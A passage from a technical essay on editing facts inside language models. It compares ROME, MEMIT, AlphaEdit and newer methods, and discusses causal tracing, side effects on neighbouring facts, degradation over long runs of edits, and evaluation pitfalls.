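| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
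| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

An unedited model sometimes already prefers the false answer, so it doesn't score 0 and 100. In single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME lowers specificity by less than three points, while fine-tuning (ordinary training on the new fact) leaves the model wrong about most neighbours.

These scores only compare two candidate answers, so an edit to Gazi University can count as a success even if the model's most probable answer is neither Glasgow nor Ankara. The neighbourhood prompts are all about other subjects, so they don't measure changes in the model's other answers about Gazi University, where the key–value picture predicts the greatest risk of side effects.

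### Editing thousands of facts

ROME handles a few edits well, but on GPT-J its scores were already falling by the time 32 edits had been made. After 10,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50, about what random guessing between the two answers would give. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method designed to insert thousands of facts at once.

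Unlike ROME, MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each layer tend to do less harm. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3, where the MLP supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the remainder. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step, because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

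Within a layer, MEMIT also handles all the new facts together:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to $W$, the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the corresponding gaps between wanted and current values. $C_0$ corresponds to $C$ in ROME, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME forces the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT only makes the errors on new and old pairs small overall. That compromise is worthwhile when there are thousands of edits.

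MEMIT stores each inserted fact as the sum of six contributions, each written into a weight matrix that holds thousands of others. By CounterFact's measure, the edits to GPT-J still work 98.9% of the time, which fits Egan's view that a state can be separable without being a distinct part.

In AlphaEdit, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give up the compromise in favour of the old facts. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that none of these keys use. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything else from the edit. Since $PK_0$ would then be zero,

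$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the values for all the preserved keys stay exactly as they were. The editor is free to choose the $\Delta$ that best fits the new facts. A further term protects earlier edits in the same way that MEMIT protects old keys, by making changes to them costly.

Preserving one key's value restricts the edit and can change the values of other keys, as the two-dimensional example shows. If Milan's key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, must keep its value, the only direction left for the edit is $(0.8, -0.6)$. An edit along it can still give Rome its new value in full without changing Milan's. But it shifts the value for the key $(0, 1)$, which the original edit left alone, by $(0.75, -0.75)$. If we preserve that key's value too, no direction is left and Rome's value can't change. Real models have far more room, with 14,336 numbers to a key in Llama 3 8B. Even so, Fang and colleagues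 found that exactly unused directions are rare, so they treat a direction as free if the keys have almost no component along it. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a limited sample of keys can only give an estimate of the free directions. The guarantee is therefore approximate in practice.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reran the published code and got nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores on Llama 3, but a much lower consistency score. The consistency score measures how similar the edited model's writing about the subject is to encyclopedia articles about things that really have the new property. Fang and colleagues reported 32.4 for the edited model and 24.1 for the unedited one, while the rerun gave 3.4 for the edited model. If the lower figure is right, the edited models pick the correct word in short test sentences but write longer passages that hardly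 reflect the new fact.

### The best method in 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that all these methods minimise versions of one quantity:

$$\lambda_1\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2$$

The first part is the error on the new facts, whose target values are in $V_1$, and the second is the error on the old facts. The result is ROME when $\lambda_1$ grows without limit and essentially AlphaEdit when $\lambda_2$ does. MEMIT lies between them.

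Their own method, MEMIT-BE, has the best claim to be the strongest of the family at the end of 2026. It is meant for edits that arrive one at a time, as real news does. Earlier methods do much worse on these than on a single large batch, and in their tests on Llama 3 both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. MEMIT-BE keeps the original weights and a running summary of every key edited so far. For each new edit it calculates the weights that one joint edit of all the facts would have produced:

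$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta_{\text{old}} + (r - \Delta_{\text{old}}\,k)\,(A^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

Here $k$ is the key of the new fact, $r$ is its gap measured on the original weights, and $A$ is the summary of old and edited keys, including $k$. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{old}}\,k$ removes the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for that key. If the editor moves Rome and then Milan, the calculation for Milan must subtract the 60% of Rome's change that Milan has already received. The result matches a joint edit exactly if the method edits one layer, or several layers whose targets don't depend on one another.

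After 10,000 single edits to the model Qwen3-8B, MEMIT-BE had an efficacy of 91.3% on CounterFact, a paraphrase score of 49.0% and a specificity of 8.8%. These scores look much worse than those in the table above, but Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the expected object to be the model's top answer. On a similar measure in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), an unedited model has a specificity of only 10.6%, so editing probably doesn't cause most of the shortfall in specificity. The low paraphrase score is harder to explain this way. After the first 1,000 edits, when efficacy was still 98.8%, the paraphrase score was only 54.4%, which means the new fact wasn't the model's first choice in nearly half of the rewordings.

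The ranking is provisional. The main comparison in Liu and colleagues omits newer methods such as *BetaEdit* (2026), which comes from some of the same researchers and keeps working on Llama 3 in long runs of edits where AlphaEdit's scores fall to zero. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) describes another variant that raises specificity on Llama 3 from AlphaEdit's 77.2 to 80.0. Results also vary a lot between models. *ALOE* (2026) compares five established editors and finds AlphaEdit the strongest overall, though it is competitive on Llama 2 and much less specific on Llama 3.

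### What the methods take for granted

All these calculations treat $W$ as a store of key–value pairs. MEMIT is derived by explicitly assuming that training has left $W$ as the best possible fit to such a list. Edits based on this assumption do well on the standard metrics, but the model may still organise its knowledge differently.

The pairs also run in one direction, from a subject to its properties. Editing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" doesn't change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", and changing both takes two edits. Most people would call these two sentences one belief, so the items that ROME and MEMIT write are in this respect smaller than ordinary beliefs, although the value they replace covers everything the model knows about a subject.

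A successful edit does not by itself show that the old fact was stored in the weights that changed. The update works whatever $W$ contains, because $W$ only enters the formula through its current output for the edited key. In the worked example, $W$ was the identity matrix, which stores no facts, and the edit still succeeded perfectly. An editor can probably write a new fact into any layer where the subject has a distinctive key and the output has enough influence on the answer. As evidence of storage, Meng and colleagues also argued that edits worked best around the layers that tracing had picked out, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that later work found the best layers to edit aren't always the ones tracing picks out.

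A successful edit doesn't show that the old association is gone. ROME leaves 47 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL untouched, and the search for $v_*$ only requires that the model end up predicting "France". If other layers still contribute "Italy", a strong enough value at layer 18 will override them without removing the old association. Rewording the prompt does little to reveal this, because every rewording that names Rome produces much the same key and so triggers the same new value. Asking for a list of Italian cities reveals more, because that key doesn't occur until the model writes "Rome", and until then the edit has nothing to act on.

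## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell us where to edit it?

If a model stores one fact in an early layer and another in a late one, edits should work best when each fact is changed in the layer that stores it. ROME edits every fact in the same layer of a given model, within the region where tracing effects and edit success are both highest on average. These averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact didn't show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares tracing and editing one fact at a time.

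### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

They used GPT-J, which has six billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completes correctly. To trace a fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert the false object at layer 1, and separately at layers 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

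$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new object. The score is 1 if the edit makes the model certain of the new object and 0 if it changes nothing.

Tracing effects peaked at different layers for different facts. Many peaks fell outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9), for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to layer 6 worked very slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive.

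Hase and colleagues also measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both raised the figure only to 94.8%.

One possible reason is that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing recovers a true answer from a corrupted prompt, whereas editing makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. To test this, Hase and colleagues applied four methods (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five) to five versions of the editing problem, some much closer to tracing than others. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the versions are as follows.

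| Version | What the edit tries to achieve | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when noise obscures the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise obscures the subject | 3.2 points |

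Fact forcing has little practical use, but it shares its noisy prompt and target with tracing. At best, when five layers were fine-tuned, the tracing effect raised the variance explained from 63.4% to 66.6%. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better. The erasure result is perhaps more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with removing it.

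### How much was left for tracing to explain?

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, where the average score must have been close to zero, judging from the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report. A variable that only distinguished layer 28 from the other eight would therefore explain nearly all the variance. Edits almost always succeeded at those eight layers, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

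This ceiling weakens the claim that tracing can't tell better layers from worse ones, but not the finding that edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little. Testing the claim requires a measure with more room to vary, such as the paraphrase score. For ROME, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that score, leaving most of it unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%. Some of the remaining variance is presumably noise, since CounterFact puts unrelated text in front of its paraphrases, but MEMIT gave nearly the same result, going from 24.6% to 26.9%. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, edits at a given layer tended to do somewhat worse for facts with larger tracing effects there, so even the small predictive value of tracing isn't a reason to edit at the layers where its effects are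 largest.

Hase and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero and measures the damage. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a match with editing should have been easiest to find. For those facts, tracing raised the variance explained from 92.7% to 92.9%, though this comparison is also limited by how little variance was left to explain.

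Tracing may also place the same fact in different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. A measurement that varies this much is unlikely to correlate strongly with editing success. A better measurement of where a fact is stored might still predict that success, but this result gives editors no reason to rely on the current one.

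### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and reordering layers badly damages a model.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more detailed account of how this could happen. It studies activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt but replace some of its activations with those from another. Suppose the model is completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers patch in part of an MLP's key from "The Colosseum is in". In a typical transformer, the key has four times as many numbers as the MLP's output, so the weight matrix $W$ must send at least three quarters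 of the possible directions in the key to zero. The two keys may differ along one of these disconnected directions, $d$, without affecting the answer. They may also match along a dormant direction, $e$, which would push the answer towards "Rome" if something activated it.

Now suppose the researchers patch only along the diagonal between $d$ and $e$. If both have length one and are at right angles, the MLP's output changes by

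$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(d^{\top}k_{\text{Colosseum}} - d^{\top}k_{\text{Eiffel}}\big)\,We$$

The difference between the landmarks comes entirely from $d$, which the layer normally ignores, and the effect on the answer comes entirely from $e$, which the layer wasn't using. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, such patches often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and replacing the whole key did almost nothing. If the layer had been supplying the landmark's location, replacing the whole key should have worked at least as well as the patch. They also showed that ROME edits in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers closely resemble an intervention of this kind. ROME can therefore succeed in a layer by creating a pathway there, even if the layer had nothing to do with the fact.

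An edit of this kind would be an override, so its success would be no evidence that the old fact was a separate item.

A second explanation is that the model stores the fact several times. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports cases in which two groups of neurons (single numbers in an MLP's key) each seem to hold the same fact, and the model needs at least one group active to get it right. Facts stored this way could still be separable. A clerk who keeps a card for Rome in each of three cabinets has to change three cards, but he can leave Milan's alone. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the editing results, though, because if an editor changes one copy and the model then gives the new answer, something must have overridden the other copies.

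The third explanation is that tracing finds the activations that carry a fact, not the weights that supplied it. Hase and colleagues take this view and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. If they are right, their result has no bearing on separability, because a fact could have its own weights even if tracing pointed somewhere else.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about a successfully edited model. If the edit overrode the old fact, or changed only one of several copies, the old fact should still be recoverable with the right method.

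### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

Researchers often support a claim about where a fact is stored by editing that location and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. But the editing method ROME works at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so its success at one layer isn't good evidence that the fact was stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where evidence from editing looks about as strong as it could be but is still misleading. Their target was truthfulness in general rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in Alpaca-7B as representing whether an answer is true. Adding a simple correction to the activations of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads was much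 less effective, so the chosen heads seemed special.

But the correction was derived from the same activations used to choose the heads. Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The edits they found at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model, and those at random heads were often just as good. They then edited single heads picked at random, and five of the 24 edits matched the full fine-tuning. If truthfulness were located in whichever head controls it best, it would be in at least five places. The chosen heads had a slight advantage in multiple-choice tests, so they may still be special in some other way.

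A different failure appears in research on the knowledge neuron thesis, the claim that models recall facts from MLP weights that work as a memory of keys and values. In its most specific form, the thesis holds that a fact typically depends on two to five neurons, which researchers find by measuring how strongly each neuron influences the answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron associated with the singular words "this" and "that" and another with the plurals "these" and "those". The grammatical patterns were as localized as facts, and in the same layers.

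Switching these neurons off changed the probabilities but rarely the answer. In the four grammatical tests Niu and colleagues report, at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural flipped. Similar edits to facts had succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to appear with plurals but has no grammatical tie to them. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

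Niu and colleagues' evidence counts against the idea that a few neurons contain a fact and determine the answer by themselves. It doesn't show that the model has no discrete state for the fact, because the rest of that state could be in other neurons or in attention. The number of neurons a pattern of word use occupies also doesn't settle whether the pattern can amount to knowledge. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. They think researchers have looked at too little of the mechanism.

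### When location does matter

Guo, Syed and colleagues' *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) provides the best evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can help us edit it. The paper distinguishes two stages in recalling which sport an athlete plays. In the lookup stage, certain MLPs add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete. In the extraction stage, later components take the sport from that representation and turn it into an answer. Methods like causal tracing assess components by their effect on the final output, which Guo and colleagues argue favours extraction components over lookup components.

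To find the lookup stage, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then edited three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. They fine-tuned only the chosen components, and kept the number of adjustable weights the same for the lookup stage as for the components that tracing picked out.

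The differences appeared when they tested the edited models in ways the training had not covered. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup stage led the model to choose the new sport more often than edits elsewhere, with an advantage of more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and then asked about the other half. After edits guided by tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly replaced facts, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Probes could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of the models whose edits were guided by tracing.

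These results are what one would expect from an override. The edit changed how the model expressed the fact but left the fact itself largely in place. The retraining result also suggests that the edits weren't independent, because undoing them for some athletes undid them for others. The location of the edit hardly mattered when Hase and colleagues measured whether the model gave the new answer, but it mattered a great deal when Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer was gone.

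The evidence is strongest for a small and somewhat artificial group of facts. The athletes played only three sports, so a probe could easily find the lookup stage. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for that, so Guo and colleagues used a more elaborate method that measures how much each MLP contributes through the extraction components. Edits to the lookup stage again did best on paraphrases and multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was uninformative because none of the edited models relearned much. When the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, for example from basketball to golf, most edit locations performed about equally well.

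### Larger and newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and Hase and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not extend to larger models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested the choice of layer in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact, then compared the results with those from the single layer that worked best overall. On CounterFact, edits at the single layer succeeded 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% of the time in the other two models, compared with 100% when using the best layer for each fact. The best single layer varied between models but was similar across datasets.

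WikiBio, a dataset of longer passages about people, leaves more room for improvement. In Gemma 3, the layer selected by tracing had a success rate of 68.2%, the best single layer 85.4%, and the best layer for each fact 93.0%. Even a perfect method for finding each fact's best layer would therefore gain less than eight points over the best single layer, and the true gain is probably smaller because some of the many attempts succeed by chance. Datta and colleagues found that tracing worked better than choosing a layer at random, but they got better results still by picking the layer where the weight changes favouring the old answer and those favouring the new one overlap most.

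Tracing has also given mixed results in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) located facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, using tracing and two other methods, and the three methods largely agreed. In LLaDA, the layers with stronger tracing effects were also better to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, tracing effects and editing success followed different patterns across the layers. These results are averages over many facts, like those of Meng and colleagues, so even the agreement in LLaDA doesn't show that tracing could guide the editing of a particular fact. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

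Some studies do report that localization improves editing, though the gains can be small. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to a version of Gemma 3 succeeded 94.8% of the time when made in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input.

### Scattered facts and separate facts

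The results for GPT-J show only that tracing doesn't identify where to edit. They don't show that storage is holistic, because tracing may not have found the facts. Agreement between localization methods wouldn't prove that they had found the facts either, since the three methods that Park and Jo used could share a mistake. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against another is circular. It avoids the problem by choosing which weights will store certain information before the model learns it, so researchers can compare the location a method finds with the true one.

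A fact could be scattered like the word processor's sentences and still be separate from other facts, so proving that no fact has a single location would not show that facts lack discrete states. Whether a fact is separate depends more on how much it shares with its neighbours than on how widely it is spread.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) directly tests how shared structure affects the removal of knowledge. The experiments varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models whose unwanted knowledge shared less structure with their other knowledge could lose it with less damage to what they were meant to keep. The experiments removed knowledge rather than replacing one fact with another, but they suggest that separability is a matter of degree and that models trained on the same data can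 differ in it.

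## Can one fact be changed while the rest stay as they were?

In the standard tests, a single ROME edit usually leaves facts about other subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. When they made the same edit with two older methods, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. With ROME, it still gave Millikan's field as astronomy, which is wrong but matches its answer before the edit.

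Averaged over 2,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J, ROME lowered specificity from 83.0% to 78.9%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 10.3%. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move scored 78.6%. But its new facts carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases, compared with 99.1% for ROME, so it avoided damage partly by changing less.

These results are weaker evidence for separability than they appear, because the neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. A ROME edit takes full effect only when the model reads that subject's name, so the standard test leaves out the prompts in which the edit is most active.

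### Mentioning the edited fact

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounterFact+, a version of the CounterFact dataset that puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

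| GPT-J, single edits | Specificity on CounterFact | Specificity on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, presumably because a false sentence about Darrieux can lead to wrong answers even without an edit. A fair test therefore compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. The model edited with ROME scores four points below the unedited one in the standard test and 30 points below it in the harder one. In the smaller GPT-2 XL, the gap grows from two points to 38.

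Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe edited facts as "loud". After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, a small version of GPT-2 completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt had already mentioned the Louvre. If the model still gives its usual answer when the prompt doesn't mention the Louvre, the edit has suppressed Obama's birthplace in some contexts without overwriting it. This is still spillover, but it's weak evidence that the two facts are stored together.

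### Other facts about the same subject

Other facts about the edited subject are a harder test, because ROME replaces everything stored under the subject's key. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 1,683 facts in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model should still complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" correctly. Before editing, GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new object on 79.7% of such prompts. After a ROME edit, it did so on only 11.9%, so an answer like "New York" was usually rated likelier than the real colour. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 92.7% to 29.4%.

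*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found smaller but still substantial losses on its own dataset, FINE-KED. The paper also introduced DiKE, an editor designed to protect a subject's other facts. DiKE uses an extra network, trained once in advance, to split the model's representation of the subject into one part for the relation being edited and another for everything else. It then edits the first part while changing the second as little as possible. The table compares DiKE with older methods on Llama 3 8B.

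| Llama 3 8B | Facts about similar subjects (CounterFact) | Other facts about the same subject (FINE-KED) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| ROME | 77.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 80.9 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 82.8 | 70.6 |

Fine-tuning ruins the model's answers about similar subjects but does less harm than ROME to other facts about the edited subject. The same reversal occurs in GPT-J. This makes sense if fine-tuning on "Rome is in France" mostly teaches the model to answer "France" when asked for a country, while ROME teaches it to produce "France" when "Rome" appears in the prompt. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) similarly faults ROME and related methods for editing the representation of the subject while largely ignoring the relation. The pattern of damage therefore depends on the editing method, so neither pattern alone can show how the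 model stores its facts.

Zhang and colleagues also edited up to eight facts about one subject at once. This is a demanding test of separability because the model must give a different new answer for each relation. ROME's performance fell sharply as the number of edits grew, but DiKE still changed nearly all the facts in most of the models. Facts that share a key in ROME's scheme can therefore change separately when the editing method takes the relation into account.

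*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked independent facts close to the edited one, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to his club. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is designed mainly to protect old facts, had the highest figure, at 71.2%. It protects a broad sample of keys from Wikipedia, which evidently doesn't do enough for the facts nearest the edit.

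### Many edits in a row

Damage that is too small to notice after one edit can still accumulate. Suppose that each edit shifts the output for some unedited key by 1% of the shift it gives its own target, and that every target shift has the same size, $g$. After $n$ edits, the total disturbance is roughly

$$0.01\,g\sqrt{n} \quad \text{or} \quad 0.01\,g\,n$$

The first figure applies if the shifts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, and the second if they all point the same way. After 10,000 edits, the first equals $g$, so an unedited fact has moved as far as an edited one, and the second is a hundred times larger. The calculation simplifies real editing, where each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed, but it shows why overlapping keys become more of a problem as edits accumulate.

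ROME breaks down after relatively few edits. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on facts unrelated to the edited ones. After 50 edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity had risen about 200 times as much with ROME as with MEMIT. The increase with fine-tuning was between the two, so ROME had already lost the advantage it has over fine-tuning in single edits.

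Overlap is only part of the explanation. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that long runs of edits make the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, grow out of proportion. A layer with much larger weights can outweigh the other layers' contributions to the hidden state. They call this "importance hacking", because the edits succeed by giving the edited layers more influence over the answer. They also found that the methods overfit to each new fact. Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for each new value earlier and limits the growth of the matrix. It made 10,000 edits in sequence without reducing the model's performance on other tasks.

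The evidence on AlphaEdit conflicts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* extended the original test from 3,000 edits to 10,000. All four models kept high efficacy through the first 2,000 edits, then diverged. GPT-J dropped at 5,000 edits and then recovered almost completely. General language abilities declined gradually in the models that started with good scores, but none collapsed. By contrast, *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 7,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit retained only 2% of the new facts and scored zero on unrelated ones. Some of the disagreement may come from how many edits each team made at a time. We should expect some decline, because AlphaEdit protects old knowledge only approximately and, as *FedAlphaEdit* points out, the small changes to it accumulate over successive edits.

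Several newer methods keep working through more edits. On Llama 3, MEMOIR itself retained 87% of 15,000 new facts and scored 78% on rewordings and 98% on unrelated facts. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, RLEdit, stayed stable over 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) took RLEdit and a similar method, UltraEdit, to 20,000 edits on the instruction-tuned version of that model. It attributes their stability to a normalization step that keeps successive updates nearly perpendicular and the size of the weights steady. With this step, early edits also help later ones succeed. Nearly perpendicular updates should keep the disturbance close to the lower of the two figures above. But in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every method tested on long runs of edits to Llama 3.1 8B eventually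 declined, though at different points.

Standard scores can also understate how much editing changes a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT in a single batch. Specificity on CounterFact fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most likely next word changed on 23.2% of the same prompts. On zsRE, it changed on 54.0% of the prompts even though the standard score rose. RLEdit changed it on 97.4% of the CounterFact prompts, although one large batch may be an unfair test of a method built for long sequences of edits. These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge, because a different next word doesn't always mean a lost fact. A model may, for example, switch from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT".

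### Letting the edited model answer freely

An edit has to work before we can learn anything about separability from its side effects, and older tests made success look much more common than it was. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and tried to correct the ones a model got wrong by editing it. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. The gap came mainly from how the models were tested, not from the questions. On CounterFact, changing only the testing method lowered the average success rate across three models from 96.5% to 55.7%.

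Yang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions, changing one feature of the test at a time. ROME's results show how much each feature had inflated the score.

| Change to the test | ROME's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: the test prompt is identical to the edit prompt | 98.5% |
| Add an instruction to answer the question | 93.0% |
| Make the model build on its own words, not on the correct ones | 85.1% |
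| Give no credit for partly correct answers | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The third row removes teacher forcing. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a test with teacher forcing gives the model "Wilhelm Conrad" before asking for the last word, even if the model would have started with a different name.

The largest drop came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own, whereas the older tests cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. Without the cut-off, an edited model might give Röntgen's name and then repeat it over and over, or add something irrelevant or false. Some of this may have nothing to do with editing, since models without conversational training often continue past an answer. But we might also expect it from an edit that makes a phrase very likely and supplies nothing more about it.

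When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the average success rate across all methods and models was 9.3%. ROME and MEMIT retained at most 0.2% of the edits, while a version of fine-tuning retained 40.5% on average. None of the three scored above 20.4% on unrelated questions, where 100% means no damage. GRACE, which leaves the weights alone and stores its edits in an added lookup table, scored 100% on unrelated questions but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. Its perfect score isn't evidence that the model's own beliefs are separable, because GRACE never changes them.

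### Shared storage or a blunt instrument?

The way a model stores facts may make some spillover unavoidable, but no more than the least damaging editing method causes. If one method damages half of the neighbouring facts and another makes the same edit while damaging only a tenth, at least four-fifths of the first method's damage was avoidable. Both ROME and ordinary fine-tuning insert CounterFact's new facts into GPT-J almost every time, but ROME leaves nearly eight times as many answers about similar subjects correct. Most of the damage from fine-tuning must therefore come from the method rather than from how the model stores facts.

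But the size of this advantage varies between models. After single edits to Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that ROME scored 92.0% on unrelated questions, compared with 61.0% for their version of fine-tuning. In Mistral 7B, the scores were 95.9% and 94.3%, so even fine-tuning, a fairly crude method, can change one fact in that model with little effect on distant ones.

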